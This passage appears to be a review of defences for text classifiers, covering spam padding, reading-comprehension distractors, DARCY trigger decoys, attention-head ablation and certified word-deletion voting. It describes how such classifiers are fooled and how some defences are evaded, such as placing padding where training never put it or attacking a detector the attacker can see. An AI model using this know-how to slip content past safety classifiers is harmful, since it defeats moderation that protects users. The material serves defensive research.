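Jorgensen and colleagues also tried adversarial training and found that adding ten words to half of the training spam made almost all their filters more resistant. When they used 30 words, added words then made a test message more likely to count as spam, as we would expect if the words themselves matter. However, the training and test words came from the same list, and they warn that retraining works only if senders keep using the same words.

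The position of the added text may need to match too. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, studied models that answer a question by picking out words from a paragraph. They added a distractor, a sentence that resembles an answer but concerns something else. If the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, a distractor might say that someone else moved to Chicago in 1881. They put it at the end because the first sentence of a paragraph usually introduces the topic, and a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to.

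They then trained one model, a recurrent network called BiDAF, on both ordinary paragraphs and paragraphs with distractors at the end. In a further test, they moved the distractor to the start and changed the fake answers, replacing each false name used in training with a different one. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

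| Test paragraphs | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, with new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training raised the score by 35.6 points on the familiar kind of distractor but by only 4.9 points on the new kind. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers used in training.

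The fake answers and their position changed at the same time, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would require two more conditions, one with the old fake answers at the start and one with the new ones at the end. If the model scored about 70 with the old answers at the start, it would have learned to recognise those answers wherever they appeared. If it scored about 70 with the new answers at the end, it would have learned to distrust the last sentence. The experiment doesn't prove that the defence failed because the distractor moved.

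The ordinary model scored almost the same on both kinds of distractor, so its scores give no evidence that either position was more harmful, unless the two changes cancelled out. BiDAF is also not a transformer, and a distractor competes with the right answer more directly than "lunch was lovely" competes with spam.

Even so, the result is a good reason to vary position in training. A detector trained on spam with harmless padding only at the end could learn to discount endings, and a sender could then put the spam there. Developers should add text at the start, in the middle and at the end, using many different words. They should also add it to legitimate messages, or the padding itself may become a sign of spam, as Jorgensen and colleagues' 30 words did. They should keep some words and some positions out of training so that they can test new words and new positions separately. A defence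 aimed at one position can leave another exposed, for example when He and colleagues' correction near the last token left the classifier exposed to insertions at the start.

### Planted decoys

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, set a trap for the search that produces universal triggers. To protect the label "positive" in a film review classifier, they choose decoy words, such as "queen gambit", add them to some negative training reviews and label those reviews positive. The classifier learns to treat the decoys as very strong evidence for "positive", so an attacker's search tends to find them or words close to them. A second, small network takes the classifier's last layer as input and flags the text when it detects the effect of a decoy.

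Against the standard search, this defence usually separated altered from unaltered texts almost perfectly, and it falsely flagged fewer than 1% of unaltered texts on average. In a harder test, the attacker could skip the 20 best candidates at each step of the search. The table shows the share of altered texts that the defence caught in this test with BERT. The last column is for a simpler defence, in which developers run the search on their own model several times and train a detector on the triggers they find.

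| Texts | One decoy per label | Five decoys per label | False alarms with five decoys | Detector trained on the model's own triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.7% | 85.3% | 4.0% | 95.2% |
| Subjective and objective sentences | 41.0% | 100.0% | 6.2% | 94.0% |
| Film review sentences (SST) | 1.6% | 89.4% | 1.6% | 82.5% |
| News topics | 40.7% | 94.0% | 0.1% | 84.0% |

Five decoys worked much better than one, and better than the simpler defence on three of the four collections. Finding five decoys per label took only about 14 seconds for the film reviews and 96 seconds for the news. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed.

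False alarms are a bigger problem when triggers are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages contain a trigger. At the rates for film reviews, the defence would catch about 85 of them and raise nearly 4,000 false alarms. The decoys are also real weaknesses the developer has put into the classifier, so only the second network stops anyone who discovers them from exploiting them. When Le and colleagues gave the attacker access to that network, detection fell sharply however many decoys they used.

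Planting the phrase is more useful for understanding the cause than catching attacks is. "Queen gambit" has no bearing on whether a film is good, but pairing it with a label in training was enough to make it influence the verdict. Wallace and colleagues had shown that strong triggers are often strongly associated with a label in the training data. Here the researchers created the association themselves, which is better evidence that such associations can cause the effect.

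The experiments provide less evidence about position. In a test on fake news, the defence caught up to 99% of triggers at the end of articles without assuming that they would be there. But that classifier was a convolutional network that keeps only the strongest response to each pattern anywhere in the text, so it would largely ignore position anyway. The defence also doesn't work against a sender who picks ordinary words from legitimate mail without running a search, because only a search would lead the sender to the decoys.

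### Switching off attention heads

A more recent defence switches off some of a trained transformer's attention heads, the parallel attention calculations in each layer. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, set the output of one head at a time to zero to find the heads through which altered words changed the verdict. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on human comments from Jigsaw and machine-written statements from ToxiGen. The table shows accuracy on altered texts, which was at most 0.2% without a defence.

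| Classifier and texts | Two heads switched off | Adversarial training on shifted embeddings | Altered texts added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66.0% | 42.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73.1% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29.1% | 35.0% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 29.8% | 38.7% | 58.9% |

Switching off attention heads needs no retraining and reduced accuracy on unaltered texts by one point or less. On Jigsaw, adding altered texts to the training data reduced that accuracy by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Switching off heads chosen using one half of the altered texts worked equally well on the other half, to within one point.

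These figures make the method look safer than it is. Only 583 of the 7,400 attacked Jigsaw comments were toxic. The attack changed BERT's verdict on 5,026 comments, so at least 88% of those were harmless comments that BERT then called toxic. Switching off a head that detects toxicity corrects many of these errors, but it does little to stop a sender who wants abuse to pass as harmless.

Further results in the paper point the same way. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, switching off the two heads reduced accuracy on unaltered comments by 1.67 points when 10% of them were toxic and by 36.88 points when 90% were. If $a$ is the loss of accuracy on toxic comments and $b$ the gain on harmless ones, then

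$$0.1a-0.9b=1.67,\qquad 0.9a-0.1b=36.88$$

The solution is $a\approx41$ and $b\approx3$, so the defended model would miss about 41 more of every 100 toxic comments and wrongly flag about 3 fewer of every 100 harmless ones. The extra misses seemed to matter little in the main comparison because few of those comments were toxic.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also tried Llama Guard 2, a decoder with 1,024 heads, on ToxiGen. Switching off a single head restored 37.3% accuracy on altered texts, but they did not measure the effect on accuracy for unaltered ones.

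All these attacks replaced words, so the study doesn't cover benign insertions and can't show whether position matters. Researchers could still use the technique to find out, by inserting the same words at the start and at the end and seeing which heads the effect depends on. If switching off heads that attend to nearby tokens removed the words' extra effect at the start but preserved their effect elsewhere, that would be direct evidence of a structural or readout effect.

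### Voting over copies with missing words

The last defence comes with a mathematical guarantee. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) makes many copies of a message and deletes each word of each copy with a fixed probability $p$. A classifier trained on such copies then classifies each one, and the majority verdict is used.

Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and a sender adds three words to a spam message. The chance that a copy loses all three is $0.9^3$, or 73%, and what remains is a random copy of the original message. If 98% of the original copies counted as spam, at least 0.73 × 0.98 = 71% of the copies of the longer message will too, whatever the added words are and wherever they stand. The guaranteed share falls to 52% with six added words, which is still a majority, and to 47% with seven.

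The general certificate covers any mix of added, deleted and replaced words. If $g$ is the winning label's lead over the runner-up as a share of the votes, the verdict can't change with up to

$$r=\left\lfloor\log_p\!\left(1-\frac g2\right)\right\rfloor$$

edits. The brackets mean rounding down. Since the detector estimates the votes from a sample, it uses a cautious estimate of $g$, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. Even with a unanimous vote, the formula allows only six edits at a deletion rate of 90%. A higher rate allows more edits but leaves less text to classify, as the results for spam show. The messages had 228 words on average, and undefended RoBERTa classified 98.02% of them correctly.

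| Deletion rate | Words left in an average message | Accuracy | Median number of certified edits | Highest possible number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46 | 97.81% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 23 | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 11 | 97.81% | 10 | 13 |
| 99% | 2 | 84.19% | 25 | 68 |

With 95% of the words missing, accuracy was almost as high as without the defence. Each copy kept about 11 scattered words, so the classifier lost most of the information about which words stood together and how far they were from the start, and voting across many copies can't restore it. Spam in this collection therefore seems easy to recognise from its words alone, which supports the first view as an account of the task, though an ordinary RoBERTa model may still use position when it has the whole message. Film reviews depended more on the missing information, with accuracy falling from 93.47% without the defence to 85.58%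 at the same deletion rate.

The certificate doesn't support any one of the four views over the others. It covers up to a fixed number of edits, regardless of why they work, so it holds equally for words at the start, middle and end of a message.

A detector that only has to handle added words can offer a stronger guarantee by starting from the message it receives. Suppose 99% of the copies count as legitimate at a deletion rate of 90%. Leaving sampling error aside, the message can't be a blocked spam message with 37 words added. If it were, about 2% of the copies would have lost all 37 words, and at least half of those would count as spam. That would be slightly more than 1% of all copies, but only 1% counted as spam. The guarantee weakens quickly when the vote is less one-sided. If 90% of the copies count as legitimate, it covers only 15 added words.

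In practice, the benefit varies by dataset. Huang and colleagues also tested the defence, at a deletion rate of 90%, against an automated attack that inserts words. Accuracy under attack rose from 28.1% to 71.1% on film reviews and from 58.6% to 91.7% on satirical and real news, but only from 94.8% to 94.9% on spam, where undefended RoBERTa already resisted the attack well. A rival defence that masks words instead of deleting them reached 81.9% on the film reviews, although its certificate covers only replaced words. The researchers think their own method faced a stronger attack because the method runs faster, which allowed more attempts within the ten-minute limit.

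The main drawback is the amount of computation. The researchers used 1,000 copies for each verdict and another 4,000 for each certificate, although the copies are much shorter than the message. A mail service could use the method only for messages with scores near the threshold, but it would then miss messages whose scores an insertion had already moved far to the harmless side.

A fixed deletion rate suits some messages better than others, because a rate that leaves 23 words of an average message leaves only three words of a 30-word one. The same four researchers addressed this a year later. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raise the rate with the length $n$ of the message:

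$$p(n)=\max\!\left(p_{\min},\,1-\frac kn\right)$$

Above a certain message length, each copy then keeps about $k$ words. With $k=22$, the deletion rate is 90% for a 220-word message and 97.8% for a 1,000-word message. Added words now change the deletion rate as well as the text, so the proof has to allow for both.

On four collections, including spam, this version and a more finely tuned one increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50%, while accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two points. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase corresponds to only about four more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by the choice of words and places. In the earlier spam results, going from six to ten edits added 28 orders of magnitude.

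These certificates work better against the short triggers of three to eight tokens in Xu and colleagues' work than against ordinary padding. In Shang and colleagues' phishing test, adding 25 words to a 100-word email clearly harmed detection, and a sender can easily add several hundred. Short messages gain least from the newer method, because it raises the deletion rate only for longer ones.
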